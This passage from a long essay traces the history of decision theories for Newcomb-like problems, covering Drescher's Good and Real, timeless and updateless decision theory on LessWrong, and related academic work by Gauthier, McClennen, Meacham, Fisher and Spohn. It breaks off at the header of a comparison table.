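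The missing rule matters greatly in cases like the smoking lesion. Drescher argued against the tickle defence by imagining a gene that only strengthens a desire everybody has. A person who knows exactly how much she wants to smoke may still not know whether the gene is responsible, so her choice could remain correlated with cancer.

### Boxes the chooser can see into

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the chooser's surroundings and simulates what the chooser will do. The chooser takes one box if and only if the snapshot recorded a state that leads, by the laws of physics, to taking one box. The predictor puts the million in the box if and only if it finds such a state. Taking one box is therefore a means to the million, although it doesn't cause the million to be there.

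Defenders of taking both boxes often say that the problem merely rewards irrationality, like an exam that gives marks for wrong answers. Drescher replied that the chooser, unlike the pupil, knows before choosing that the rewards are rigged and can take this into account.

He then made both boxes transparent. The predictor simulates what the chooser would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box. It fills the box if the simulated chooser takes only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. If the simulation is accurate, the results are:

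| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | What the chooser finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take it alone** | Take it alone | Full | $1,000,000 |
| **Take it alone** | Take both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| **Take both** | Take it alone | Empty | $0 |
| **Take both** | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |

The rules concern only what the chooser would do if they saw the million. Without that restriction, the predictor could not be right about someone who would take both boxes if the large one was full and only the large one if it was empty.

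If you see the million in the large box, then under both CDT and EDT you should take the other $1,000 too, since you already know what the boxes contain. Drescher said you should leave it, because if you took both boxes, the earlier state of the universe would have been different, the simulation would have come out differently, and the large box would be empty. All of this is contrary to fact, but so is anything an agent supposes about an act it will not perform.

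This conclusion resembles Gauthier's and McClennen's, but Drescher reached it by assessing the act itself, whereas Gauthier would have appealed to a disposition worth having and McClennen to a plan. Drescher's chooser may never have heard of the game before seeing the money. In comments on LessWrong, he objected to a theory that judges acts by dispositions. Unless a disposition physically prevents the agent from acting otherwise, the agent still needs a reason to follow it when the time comes, and Drescher saw no good explanation of why that reason should depend on having cultivated the disposition earlier. The predictor might also have taken its snapshot before the agent was born.

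A causal theorist can accept every payoff in the table and still disagree with Drescher. Parfit would have said that the disposition to leave the $1,000 is worth having but that acting on it is still a mistake. To answer him, Drescher has to explain why a chooser who can see the million should disregard its presence when she imagines taking both boxes. He conceded that his conclusion was too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk.

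### The version with two simulations

The book also considers a version in which the predictor runs two simulations and the result depends partly on chance. Drescher argued that a chooser who finds the large box empty should sometimes leave the $1,000 as well. The reason is easier to see in a simplified case where the predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it leaves the large box empty. On heads, it fills the box if a simulation shows that the chooser would leave the $1,000 even after finding the large box empty.

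A chooser who would leave the $1,000, and who takes only the large box when it is full, gets $1,000,000 on heads and nothing on tails, an average of $500,000. One who would take the $1,000 gets $1,000 either way. A chooser who knows she would leave the $1,000 can infer from an empty box that the coin landed tails. She then gives up $1,000 for the sake of a million that she would have received on heads.

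Nesov's counterfactual mugging of 2009 has the same structure as Drescher's scenario. Drescher thought Nesov had improved on it by using one simulation and telling the agent how the coin landed, and that Nesov, Yudkowsky and Dai had analyzed the problem more formally. In both scenarios the agent keeps using the probabilities from before the toss, as UDT recommends. Drescher found this easier to justify for a quantum coin. He accepted Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which each result occurs in a different branch of the universe, so the original probabilities describe something that physically exists. But he held that an agent should use them in general, even in mundane cases.

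### Cooperation and the Golden Rule

Drescher next applied the relation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $100 and the other gets nothing. He assumed that both players can find the correct solution and that each knows the other can. Each can then reason that if she cooperated, the other would too, since both solve the problem correctly. Cooperating is a means to the other's cooperation, although neither player influences the other.

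This is close to Hofstadter's argument from superrationality, which Drescher mentions. Binmore's objection applies here too, since two correct solvers would also agree if the correct solution were to defect. Drescher adds a theory of why a player may compare only the outcomes in which both choose alike. The comparison is legitimate if the other player would make the same choice as her, whichever she made, so the argument depends on his account of the means-end relation.

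Drescher replied to Yudkowsky that the players don't have to think of themselves as a single computation. If the two men played each other, any reasoning they shared would be too abstract to favour either one's payoff, but Drescher wanted money for himself. So he preferred to start from his own position and conclude that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too.

Real people are less alike than ideal solvers. Drescher hoped that a weaker link might be enough for them but knew of no satisfactory treatment of the question. His payoffs make cooperation look easier to justify than it often is. If the players match with probability r, cooperating has an expected value of 99r under EDT and defecting 100 − 99r, so cooperating is better when r is above about 50.5%. With Hofstadter's payoffs, r has to exceed about 71%.

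Drescher then extended the argument to ethics. The person you help need not be the person who helps you. Your decision whether to help a stranger may resemble other people's decisions whether to help you, even if they never learn what you did. This may be true even if they have already helped you. You then act for the sake of something you know you have, as the chooser does with transparent boxes. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a 2010 LessWrong post, gives the example of someone who takes her favourite ice cream at another person's expense. Her choice suggests that others in her position have done the same, and will do the same, for the same reason.

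Drescher thought this gave a rational basis for the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative. According to the 2010 post, he argued that people tend to call an act ethical when the agent respects such non-causal links, and selfish when the agent considers only causal ones. An agent may therefore accept a net loss from the effects of its act and still serve its own goals.

The argument applies only to the extent that people's choices resemble each other. A healthy adult who will never again be a child may ask how her treatment of children resembles any choice others are now making about her. She could point to the adults who once looked after her, but the more the situations differ, the less reason she has to think that one decision settles both. Yudkowsky, who admired the book, thought Drescher was trying to derive far too much of morality from decision theory.

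### Objections and a quiet reception

In a review also titled *Good and Real* (2009), the blogger at Bayesian Investor accepted Drescher's conclusions but found his central concept, the subjunctive relation, unconvincing. The relation seemed to lie somewhere between causation and correlation. The reviewer could not see why it should count for more than a correlation unless it is equivalent to causation, and preferred to say that taking one box causes the money to be there. That would make the relation less mysterious, but it would allow causes to come after their effects. Drescher wanted to keep the ordinary meaning of causation, in which earlier states produce later ones.

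Wei Dai also had trouble making sense of the relation. Yudkowsky regarded it as partial progress towards a solution rather than a well-defined concept, and doubted that Drescher would disagree.

Dai thought the step from Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma was a fatal flaw in the chapter on ethics. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's choice matches the chooser's because the predictor has made an effort to find out what the chooser will do. A prisoner's dilemma has no such predictor. Each player would also gain most by defecting while the other cooperates, so each has a motive to look for ways their reasoning might differ. Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ and that this could complicate the problem. He suggested that searching for a way to defect might itself count as defecting.

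Drescher could answer Dai's objection for ideal players, because he assumed that both find the correct solution. The objection has more force against the extension to ordinary life, where nothing guarantees that the players' choices match. Academic philosophers were also still disputing Lewis's claim that the Prisoners' Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. Woodward (2006) rejected it in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, published the year Drescher's book appeared.

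Daniel Dennett, who had hosted Drescher as a visiting fellow at Tufts University, strongly praised the book, but few philosophers took up its account of choice. Dai found few reviews and almost no citations, and it worried him that neither evidential nor causal decision theorists had felt a need to answer Drescher. Their silence is weak evidence about the argument, since they may not have read a book by an outsider that ranged from quantum physics to ethics. As a result, nobody in the field had tested Drescher's central concept before writers on LessWrong discovered it.

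### The metacircular proposal and Drescher's doubts

Drescher joined the discussion of TDT on LessWrong in August 2009. He suspected that the theory assumed the answer it was supposed to justify. When a TDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines the predictor's simulation doing the same, and Drescher wanted to know what justified that second step.

As an alternative he proposed "metacircular decision theory", in which the agent also chooses which facts to set aside:

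1. For each possible set of facts to set aside, it works out which act it would choose.
2. It adopts the set that leads to the best outcome.
3. It repeats the evaluation until the choice of facts no longer changes the act.
4. It rejects any set whose recommended act conflicts with what it knows, which excludes the mistake about act 6.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent could hold fixed how the simulation works and leave open which act it and the simulation will both choose. It would then take one box. If it instead held the contents of the box fixed and left open whether the simulation's choice matches its own, it would take both boxes. The first approach does better, so the agent adopts it.

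Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, objected that the agent needs some theory to judge which outcome is best before it can begin. An agent that starts with CDT at 7 a.m. will want its choices to take account of any prediction made after 7, because adopting a new way of choosing can affect those predictions. It sees no benefit in doing so for predictions made earlier, so it still takes both boxes when the prediction was made before 7. Starting from a different theory could give a different final result.

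Drescher conceded that his proposal was "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct". He called TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew, including his own. But he kept looking for cases where it wrongly treated a correlation as a means.

In February 2010 Drescher discussed a variant of the transparent-boxes problem with a digit of pi unknown to the chooser. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box if exactly one of these is true: the simulated chooser takes only that box, or the digit is zero. A TDT agent sees the million and reasons that if it took both boxes, the digit would have to be zero. As he understood the theory, the agent then treats the digit as depending on its choice, so it expects to keep the million either way and takes both boxes. But its choice can't affect the digit. Over many games with different digits, people who would leave the $1,000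 find the million about nine times in ten, compared with about once in ten for people who would take it.

That April he described another problem, which he credited partly to Dai and others, in which an agent has enough computing power to simulate its predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor has done and treat this as settled, so it may do worse than a less powerful agent. Drescher used the case to question UDT. The theory implies that the predictor's action does not depend on the agent's choice in the relevant sense, but he thought this might show only that UDT uses the wrong sense of dependence.

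Dai wrote on LessWrong that Drescher had told him he now considered both of his own approaches, the theory in *Good and Real* and the metacircular proposal, inadequate and was starting again from a fresh perspective. Dai's comment must date from after August 2009, since it mentions the metacircular proposal. The report is second-hand but agrees with what Drescher had said publicly about his own efforts. Dai added that Drescher seemed to find UDT more promising but thought it might not be the right approach either.

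## What the first rationalist papers cited, 2008 to 2010

Drescher had called TDT more promising than his own theories. When Yudkowsky wrote TDT up at length in 2010, he mentioned Drescher's book once, in a footnote that lists other decision theories without describing them. He gave some of the other forerunners much more space and left several out:

| Earlier writer | In the text of the 2010 paper | In its reference list |
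|---|---|---|
| **Hofstadter** | Named in an abstract for superrationality | Only as co-editor of an anthology |
| **McClennen** | Several pages on his 1985 chapter | The 1985 chapter |
| **Parfit** | A long quotation about the stranded driver | *Reasons and Persons* |
| **Drescher** | One footnote | *Good and Real* |
| **Gauthier, Schelling, Tennenholtz** | Not named | No entry |

Yudkowsky took the transparent version of Newcomb's problem from a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In their version, the chooser opens the opaque box first and then decides whether to take the visible $1,000 as well. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave the $1,000 after finding the million, and they used this against the argument that one-boxers must be rational because they get rich. Yudkowsky accepted that argument, along with its conclusion that the chooser should leave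 the $1,000. Drescher's book had defended the same answer at length, but it was not the first to publish the puzzle.

### Superrationality in the abstract

The longer of the paper's two abstracts says that the paper will review the prisoner's dilemma and that TDT "formalizes Hofstadter's 'superrationality'". None of the thirteen sections contains this review, and the text mentions the dilemma only in passing. The reference list has no entry for *Metamagical Themas*. Hofstadter appears there as co-editor, with Dennett, of *The Mind's I*, an anthology with a story that Yudkowsky cites on copying a human mind into a computer.

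Readers therefore learn that TDT owes something to Hofstadter but have to work out the connection themselves. Hofstadter needed a reason for players to compare only the outcomes in which they all make the same choice. An agent using TDT has such a reason when it plays against a copy of itself, because it treats both moves as outputs of the same computation.

The paper also lacks a formal statement of Yudkowsky's decision procedure, which he postpones until he has explained some extra steps and never returns to. A section on the prisoner's dilemma would have been the natural place to discuss Hofstadter, Lewis and Gauthier, so their absence from this unfinished paper is weaker evidence that he didn't know their work than it would be in a finished one.

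### The debt to Pearl

Yudkowsky fully credited his main technical source, the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He spent two sections explaining Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If two events in such a graph don't influence each other, then once you know all their common causes, learning about one gives you no further information about the other.

Yudkowsky tested this rule of Pearl's on his earlier example of two calculators. One is now in Mongolia and the other on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor but haven't done the multiplication, and you know only that the answer is 669,186 or 669,168. If you think each equally likely, a graph of the physical causes alone implies a 25% chance that Mongolia will show the first number and Neptune the second, even though you know the displays will match. Yudkowsky therefore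 extended Pearl's graphs by adding a node for the unknown result of the computation, with arrows to both displays.

He was less sure how his proposal related to recent philosophy. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he wrote that the causal decision theories he had read did not use Pearl's methods, but that this might be because he had last looked into the literature "a few years back".

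### McClennen and the cost of commitment

Yudkowsky cited McClennen to answer a challenge from Nozick. Nozick had asked one-boxers why they reject the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem but accept it in cases like the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky's version of the lesion case, a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a tendency to chew gum, but chewing gum protects against the abscesses.

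He answered that a causal agent would make different commitments in the two problems. If the agent could commit before the prediction, it would commit to taking one box, because that would cause the predictor to fill it. It would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because that could not remove the gene. The two problems therefore differ even by the standards of CDT.

In McClennen's 1985 game, a Column player known to be resolute does not have to pay for a binding device. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought it would be better still not to need resoluteness, because an agent whose choices did not depend on when it made them would also avoid the mental effort of sticking to a resolution.

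This suggests an argument against CDT, that a causal agent's choices must be inconsistent over time because Newcomb's problem makes him want to commit himself. Yudkowsky gave the causal theorist a good reply, which is that Ulysses binds himself because he expects his preferences to change, whereas Column's preferences never change. Column would like to exploit Row both before and after the commitment, and he pays for the device only to influence Row. A private resolution could even hurt Column, because if Row doesn't know about it, Row will play safe, and Column will then cooperate anyway and get 1, his worst result.

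Yudkowsky conceded that McClennen's game may not support the argument, since McClennen doesn't say that Row can foresee Column's choice no matter how Column reaches it. The predictor in Newcomb's problem can, so someone who resolved last week to take one box gets the same million as someone who decides on the spot. Yudkowsky called a problem time-invariant if an act has the same result no matter when the agent decides on it. He held that an agent who would pay to decide early in such a problem is inconsistent.

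A causal theorist can answer that the early decider causes the box to be full, while the late decider finds it already full. Yudkowsky recognized that this answer restates the original disagreement. The comparison with McClennen shows what a causal agent loses by being unable to commit, but the agent can still deny that only results matter.

### The same test applied to EDT

Yudkowsky also used the test against EDT, in a case he called Newcomb's Soda. A clinical trial randomly gives each participant one of two sodas. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Participants then choose an ice cream. Those who drank the chocolate soda receive $1,000,000 whatever they eat, and anyone who eats vanilla receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

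| When the agent decides | Chocolate | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| **Before drinking the soda** | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| **When facing the ice cream** | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Under EDT, an agent who binds herself before drinking learns nothing about which soda she will get, so she chooses vanilla for the extra $1,000. When she faces the ice cream, choosing chocolate is evidence that she drank the better soda, so she wants chocolate. But her payoff from each flavour doesn't depend on when she chose it. EDT therefore fails the test that Yudkowsky had applied to CDT, which makes it harder to dismiss the test as designed to favour one-boxers.

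In another of his examples, the predictor waits until after the choice in 10% of cases and fills the box only if the chooser has taken it alone. A causal agent who doesn't know which case he is in takes one box, because a 10% chance of causing a million is worth $100,000 to him, and so he gets the million. If a friend offers to tell him whether the predictor has already acted, he should refuse. Nine times in ten he would learn that it has, take both boxes and get $1,000, so the information would lower his expected payoff from $1,000,000 to $100,900.

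Yudkowsky said that he thought of this case after seeing the title of a paper about dynamic inconsistency and negative information values. He had not even read the abstract and could no longer say who wrote it. His reference list omits the paper, so the list is an incomplete record of what influenced him.

### From a resolution to an algorithm

Yudkowsky then called a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it would wish to have a different one. He did not always count this as a fault. If a powerful being threatened to kill your daughter unless you chose between two boxes by alphabetical order, you would have good reason to want an alphabetical algorithm, but that would not make the algorithm rational. He therefore limited his claim to problems in which the payoffs depend on what the agent chooses or would choose, not on how it reaches the choice.

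His two imaginary agents, Gloria and Reena, show where he disagreed with McClennen. Gloria always makes the choice that she benefits most from being disposed to make. Reena is a causal decision theorist who keeps her resolutions. If Reena hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction, she resolves to take one box and does as well as Gloria. If she first hears about it once the boxes are in front of her, she has made no resolution, so she takes both and gets $1,000. To match Gloria every time, she would have to resolve in advance to do whatever Gloria would do in any such problem.

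Unlike McClennen's agent, Gloria does not need an earlier plan to carry out. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* makes the same claim for TDT in Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller who follows TDT pays even if the driver made her prediction without his knowledge, as long as he has good reason to think she could predict him reasonably well.

### The chapter before McClennen's

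*Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, a 1985 collection edited by Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden, contains Gauthier's chapter on constrained maximization (pages 75 to 93) and McClennen's chapter (pages 94 to 106). Yudkowsky cites McClennen's chapter but never mentions Gauthier or his chapter.

Gauthier was in some ways the closer forerunner. His 1975 objection that straightforward maximization is not self-supporting is very close to what Yudkowsky meant by reflective inconsistency. Yudkowsky also wrote that he had never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utility of different decision algorithms. Gauthier's model of translucent players compares the expected utility of two ways of choosing, though only in one kind of problem.

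Yudkowsky and Gauthier also had similar views of how well people can read each other. Yudkowsky quoted Parfit's story of the stranded driver to answer the objection that only artificial problems depend on dispositions. He added that the rescuer could be entirely selfish, spending $20 on food and petrol to earn $100. He then wrote of human beings: "We are not perfectly transparent. But we are not perfectly opaque, either." Gauthier had called this condition translucency.

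Gauthier and Yudkowsky drew different conclusions from it. In Gauthier's model, constraint pays only if people can read each other well enough. Yudkowsky held that CDT miscalculates if other people's treatment of us depends even slightly on our dispositions, and gave 0.0001 as an example. If being a one-boxer raised the chance of a full box by that amount in Newcomb's problem, it would be worth $100, so taking both boxes would still be better, but by $900 instead of $1,000. A slight dependence therefore makes CDT's figures wrong by Yudkowsky's standard, but often doesn't change the choice.

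He also did not discuss Parfit's own view that the stranded driver's payment would still be irrational, which is the main philosophical objection to using the story as he did.

The adjacent page numbers show that a closely related argument was easy to find from a source Yudkowsky used. They don't establish that he had read Gauthier, since he may have had a copy of McClennen's chapter alone, or found it through another work.

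### The absent-minded driver

The footnote that mentions Drescher also lists "The Absent-Minded Driver", a 1997 paper by the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry. The paper analyzes a problem that UDT was meant to solve. Wei Dai had introduced UDT in August 2009 as a synthesis of ideas from LessWrong discussions and some of his own, and he discussed the paper in a LessWrong post the following month.

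Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised the puzzle. A driver has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he must stay at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he can expect

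4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. He always comes to the first exit but comes to the second only two-thirds of the time, so he thinks the chance that this is the first is 3/5. Suppose he uses this figure to choose a new p for the rest of the journey. His expected payoff is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon his plan, although he always knew that he would reach an exit and has learned nothing unexpected.

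Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit he has reached, so he should treat his choice at the other exit as fixed. If he drives on there with probability 2/3, driving on now gains him 2 on average if this is the first exit and loses him 3 if it is the second. He is at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5, so the expected gain and loss are equal (3/5 × 2 = 2/5 × 3) and he has no reason to change his plan.

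This removes the conflict, but holding the other choice fixed can also make a bad plan stable. Suppose that the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 3. A driver who always drives on gets 3. But if he expects to leave at any exit he reaches, he should leave at this one, because driving on would only take him to the second exit, where he would leave and get 0. Always leaving is therefore stable, even though it earns him only 1. Aumann, Hart and Perry had the driver choose the best of the stable plans before he sets out.

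An updateless driver doesn't need this extra step or an estimate of which exit he has reached, because he compares whole policies as they looked at the start. Dai asked why professional decision theorists had not arrived at this approach. They had agreed that whatever reasoning holds at one exit must also hold at the other, but they didn't let the driver choose for both at once. Binmore objected to Hofstadter for the same reason, arguing that a player must hold the other player's choice fixed. It is harder to defend this requirement when the other player is the same man a few minutes later, with the same payoffs and information.

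### Schelling and self-matching programs on LessWrong

At least some LessWrong readers knew some of the earlier work, despite the names missing from the 2010 paper. In July 2009, shortly before Dai and Yudkowsky outlined their theories on the site, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev wrote a post there urging other readers to study Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*.

Slepnev had also written in April about a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that receive each other's source code. He pointed out the advantage of a program that cooperates only with copies of itself, as Howard had in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004.

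TDT requires a looser match, because a predictor need not run an exact copy of the chooser. Yudkowsky imagined a predictor that simulates a man called Andy in rooms of every colour except green and finds that 999 Andys in 1,000 take one box. It can then be confident about the real Andy, whose room is green, as long as he doesn't know that green is special. Howard's program would defect if an opponent's text differed even that slightly. Howard could specify exactly what his program checked, but Yudkowsky called his own way of representing imperfect predictions "somewhat ad-hoc".

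## Academic theories close to updateless and functional decision theory, 2008 to 2013

In September 2009 Dai asked why professional decision theorists had not let the absent-minded driver choose for both exits at once. By then the philosopher Christopher Meacham had drafted an article, published in 2010, with a rule that lets the driver do this. Under this rule, agents follow the strategy that looked best before they learned anything about their situation. Two other philosophers, Justin Fisher and Wolfgang Spohn, had argued for taking one box in Newcomb's problem while relying only on ordinary causation.

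### Fisher's critical point

In the undated paper *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher tried to repair Gauthier's view that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition. Fisher's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists a talk on the theory at a graduate workshop in Tucson in June 2002 and three more between March 2004 and July 2005. The paper is not among his publications.

Under Fisher's rule, an agent should act on the disposition that it would have been best to have at the "critical point". This is the last natural opportunity before the choice for the agent's dispositions to form in the normal way. Gauthier had called a disposition rational if its holder could expect at least as much utility from it as from any other, but which disposition passes that test can depend on when it is applied. In Newcomb's problem, a disposition to take one box is worth far more than a disposition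 to take both if assessed before the prediction, but $1,000 less if assessed afterward. Fisher placed the critical point before the first event in the story, so his theory recommends taking one box.

Fisher's defense of his theory also differed from Gauthier's. Gauthier argued from the egoist's own aim of maximizing utility, which left him open to Darwall's question of why that aim should not apply directly to acts. Fisher thought that intuitions about cases could not settle the choice between his theory and CDT, so he asked what people use the concept of rationality for and argued that his theory serves that purpose better. A causal theorist could reply that calling certain habits rational may be useful even when the acts they produce are mistakes.

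As Drescher objected on LessWrong, the theory gives no reason to take only one box if the predictor acted before the agent was born, because the critical point then comes too late to affect the prediction.

### Meacham on agents who cannot bind themselves

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) starts from a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10.

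Accepting any single piece makes Eve better off, whichever others she takes, because one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she accepts every piece and ends up with −9. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne did not blame decision theory for this. If Eve could irrevocably bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, doing so would be permissible under standard theory, and she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

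Meacham called the assumption behind this defence the Binding Principle. It holds that a bad result is no evidence against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejected it because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. The defence would be reasonable if no decision rule could do better without binding, but Meacham constructed a rule that does.

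### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham called his rule cohesive decision theory. A "comprehensive strategy", CS, assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, where a problem consists of her current beliefs, her utilities and her options. Its value is

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ).

Here the wᵢ are the ways the world might be, and ic and iu are the agent's initial degrees of belief and initial utilities. In the evidential version, ic(wᵢ : CS) is the probability of wᵢ given that she follows the strategy. In the causal version, it is the probability that wᵢ would come about if she followed it. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present problem, as if she had bound herself to that strategy in advance.

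A second formula uses her present utilities, u, and her present beliefs, cr, about what her initial beliefs might have been:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ).

One of Arntzenius's cases illustrates the difference from ordinary EDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever she hears, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She always backs the Red Sox and loses $7 on average over the ten games. The evidential cohesive agent chooses the strategy that looks best before any announcement, so she always backs the Yankees and gains $7 on average.

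### Footnote 34

Meacham put most of his discussion of the theory into a single footnote. He first distinguished it from the proposals of Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman, because a cohesive agent needs no willpower, foresight or prior plan. For the same reason, she differs from Yudkowsky's Reena, who takes one box only if she heard about the problem in time to resolve to do so.

The footnote also explains why the agent can learn from experience even though she ranks strategies by her initial beliefs. Her current beliefs are part of the problem to which the strategy assigns an act, so the best strategy can prescribe different acts as she learns more. *Towards a New Decision Theory* makes a similar point about UDT with an urn of five red and five white balls. An AI has to state the probability that each ball will be red as someone draws it, and tries to maximize a logarithmic score. Consider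 what its policy should be for the second ball if the first was red and stays out of the urn. Before any draw, the chance of red then red is 2/9 and the chance of red then white is 5/18. The report p that maximizes

2/9 × log p + 5/18 × log(1 − p)

is 4/9, exactly what ordinary updating would give.

Several people had asked Meacham why anyone should follow her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. He replied that they were begging the question if they assumed that only standard theory is reasonable. He thought his own theory was justified insofar as it gave intuitively correct answers. But he conceded that some of its answers are counterintuitive, including that its evidential version takes one box when both boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Drescher considered that answer correct.

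Meacham's other example was an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home.

He left open whether an agent's "initial" beliefs are the first ones she actually had or the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence, though he preferred the second reading. The choice matters if she is born knowing what is in Newcomb's boxes. She takes both boxes if she ranks strategies by her actual first beliefs, but the evidential version recommends taking only one if she sets aside everything she knows.

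Finally, Meacham suggested extending the theory from one agent's acts at different times to the acts of different agents. A "global" strategy assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, and each agent does her part in the global strategy with the highest expected utility. This resembles superrationality, but it can coordinate only agents who want the same outcome, so it doesn't produce cooperation between selfish players. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the global strategy best for Row has Row defect and Column cooperate, which gives Row 5. The one best for Column reverses the roles. Each player does his part in the strategy he ranks highest, so both defect.

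Meacham did not claim that cohesive decision theory was correct, and allowed that standard theory might still be the most plausible overall. Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that no longer makes a decision. On that description, binding oneself to take one box can be a good idea even if someone who is still free to choose should take both. Meacham shows that a rule can secure the benefits of binding without a binding device, but a defender of CDT can still deny that the rule describes rational choice.

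### Spohn's early decision

Spohn had defended taking both boxes since 1976. Causal theorists usually explain why two-boxers end up with less money than one-boxers by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, but he came to find this explanation self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argued that a causal theorist should take one box.

He started from the distinction between deciding and acting. The causal graph of a decision problem normally includes the act and other events but leaves out the decision. Ellery Eells had included it in 1982, with an unknown factor that influences both the prediction and the chooser's decision. Eells argued that someone who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn's "shamefully simple" suggestion was that the decision itself is the common cause:

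- decision → act → money
- decision → prediction → money

The two decisions then have the same expected values that EDT assigns to the two acts, but here the decision actually influences the prediction.

Spohn called a graph that includes the agent's decisions "reflexive". He then showed how to turn it back into an ordinary graph:

1. Remove the decision. The act and the prediction remain correlated, so draw an arrow between them to record this.
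2. Remove every arrow that ends at the act, because the agent treats her act as open while she deliberates.
3. An arrow from the prediction to the act would disappear in step 2, and the graph would no longer show that the two had a common cause. In step 1, therefore, draw the arrow from the act to the prediction.

The arrow points backwards in time, but Spohn denied that it represents backward causation. It only records that one decision produced both events.

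He distinguished his view from EDT with variants of the smoking case. Like other causal theorists, he would smoke in the usual version, because a gene causes the cancer, not the desire to smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thought a rational person would try not to have the desire, and so would not smoke.

Spohn thought his account was more convincing for Kavka's toxin. The scanner detects a decision made before midnight, and the agent drinks the toxin the next day without reconsidering. Spohn held that someone who expects to decide again tomorrow has not yet decided. An observer may see a woman sincerely promise to marry and then change her mind two weeks later, but she couldn't have expected the second decision while making the first.

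This resembles McClennen's resolute choice and is open to the same objection, that the agent has no reason to drink when the time comes. Spohn's graph shows why an early decision to drink would be worthwhile, but it leaves out any later decision, which is what his opponents ask about. He had no general rule for problems with several decisions and thought nobody had one.

Newcomb's problem poses a further difficulty because the chooser may first hear of it when the boxes are already in front of her. Spohn suggested that she was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as someone may have believed for years that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever thinking about it. He admitted that this might be the weak part of his account. This suggestion also makes the early decision in his account hard to distinguish from one of Fisher's dispositions.

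Poellinger's *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013) replied to Spohn with a model in which taking one box is also rational. The model adds non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal graph. Poellinger considered this more intuitive than Spohn's model and closer to Nozick's original story. It is also closer to Drescher's approach, because it doesn't require every relevant link to be causal.

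### Evidence of independence

The dates make it very unlikely that these philosophers took their main ideas from Dai or Yudkowsky. Fisher was presenting his theory years before Dai or Yudkowsky outlined theirs on LessWrong, and Spohn presented a first version of his paper in April 2003. A draft of Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) is dated 20 May, almost three months before Dai's post. Meacham may have added details later, but he neither cites nor acknowledges any of the LessWrong writers.

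The philosophers also seem to have worked largely separately. A University of Michigan website hosts drafts of Meacham's paper and Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, apparently for a workshop whose participants Meacham thanks. Meacham and Spohn may therefore have known each other's work, but neither published paper cites the other or Fisher.

There was some contact in the other direction. Drescher's objection to Fisher shows that people discussing TDT on LessWrong knew of disposition-based decision theory.

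### Three cases compared

The table applies the theories to Newcomb's problem, the transparent-box version when the chooser sees the million, and Nesov's coin toss when the agent has lost and is asked for $100. The entries are for cases where the toss and all predictions come after Fisher's critical point, the start of the agent's life in Meacham's theory, and Spohn's early decision. Several entries apply a theory to a case its author did not discuss.

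| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Coin toss | Chooses by prior policy | Treats the decision as a shared computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
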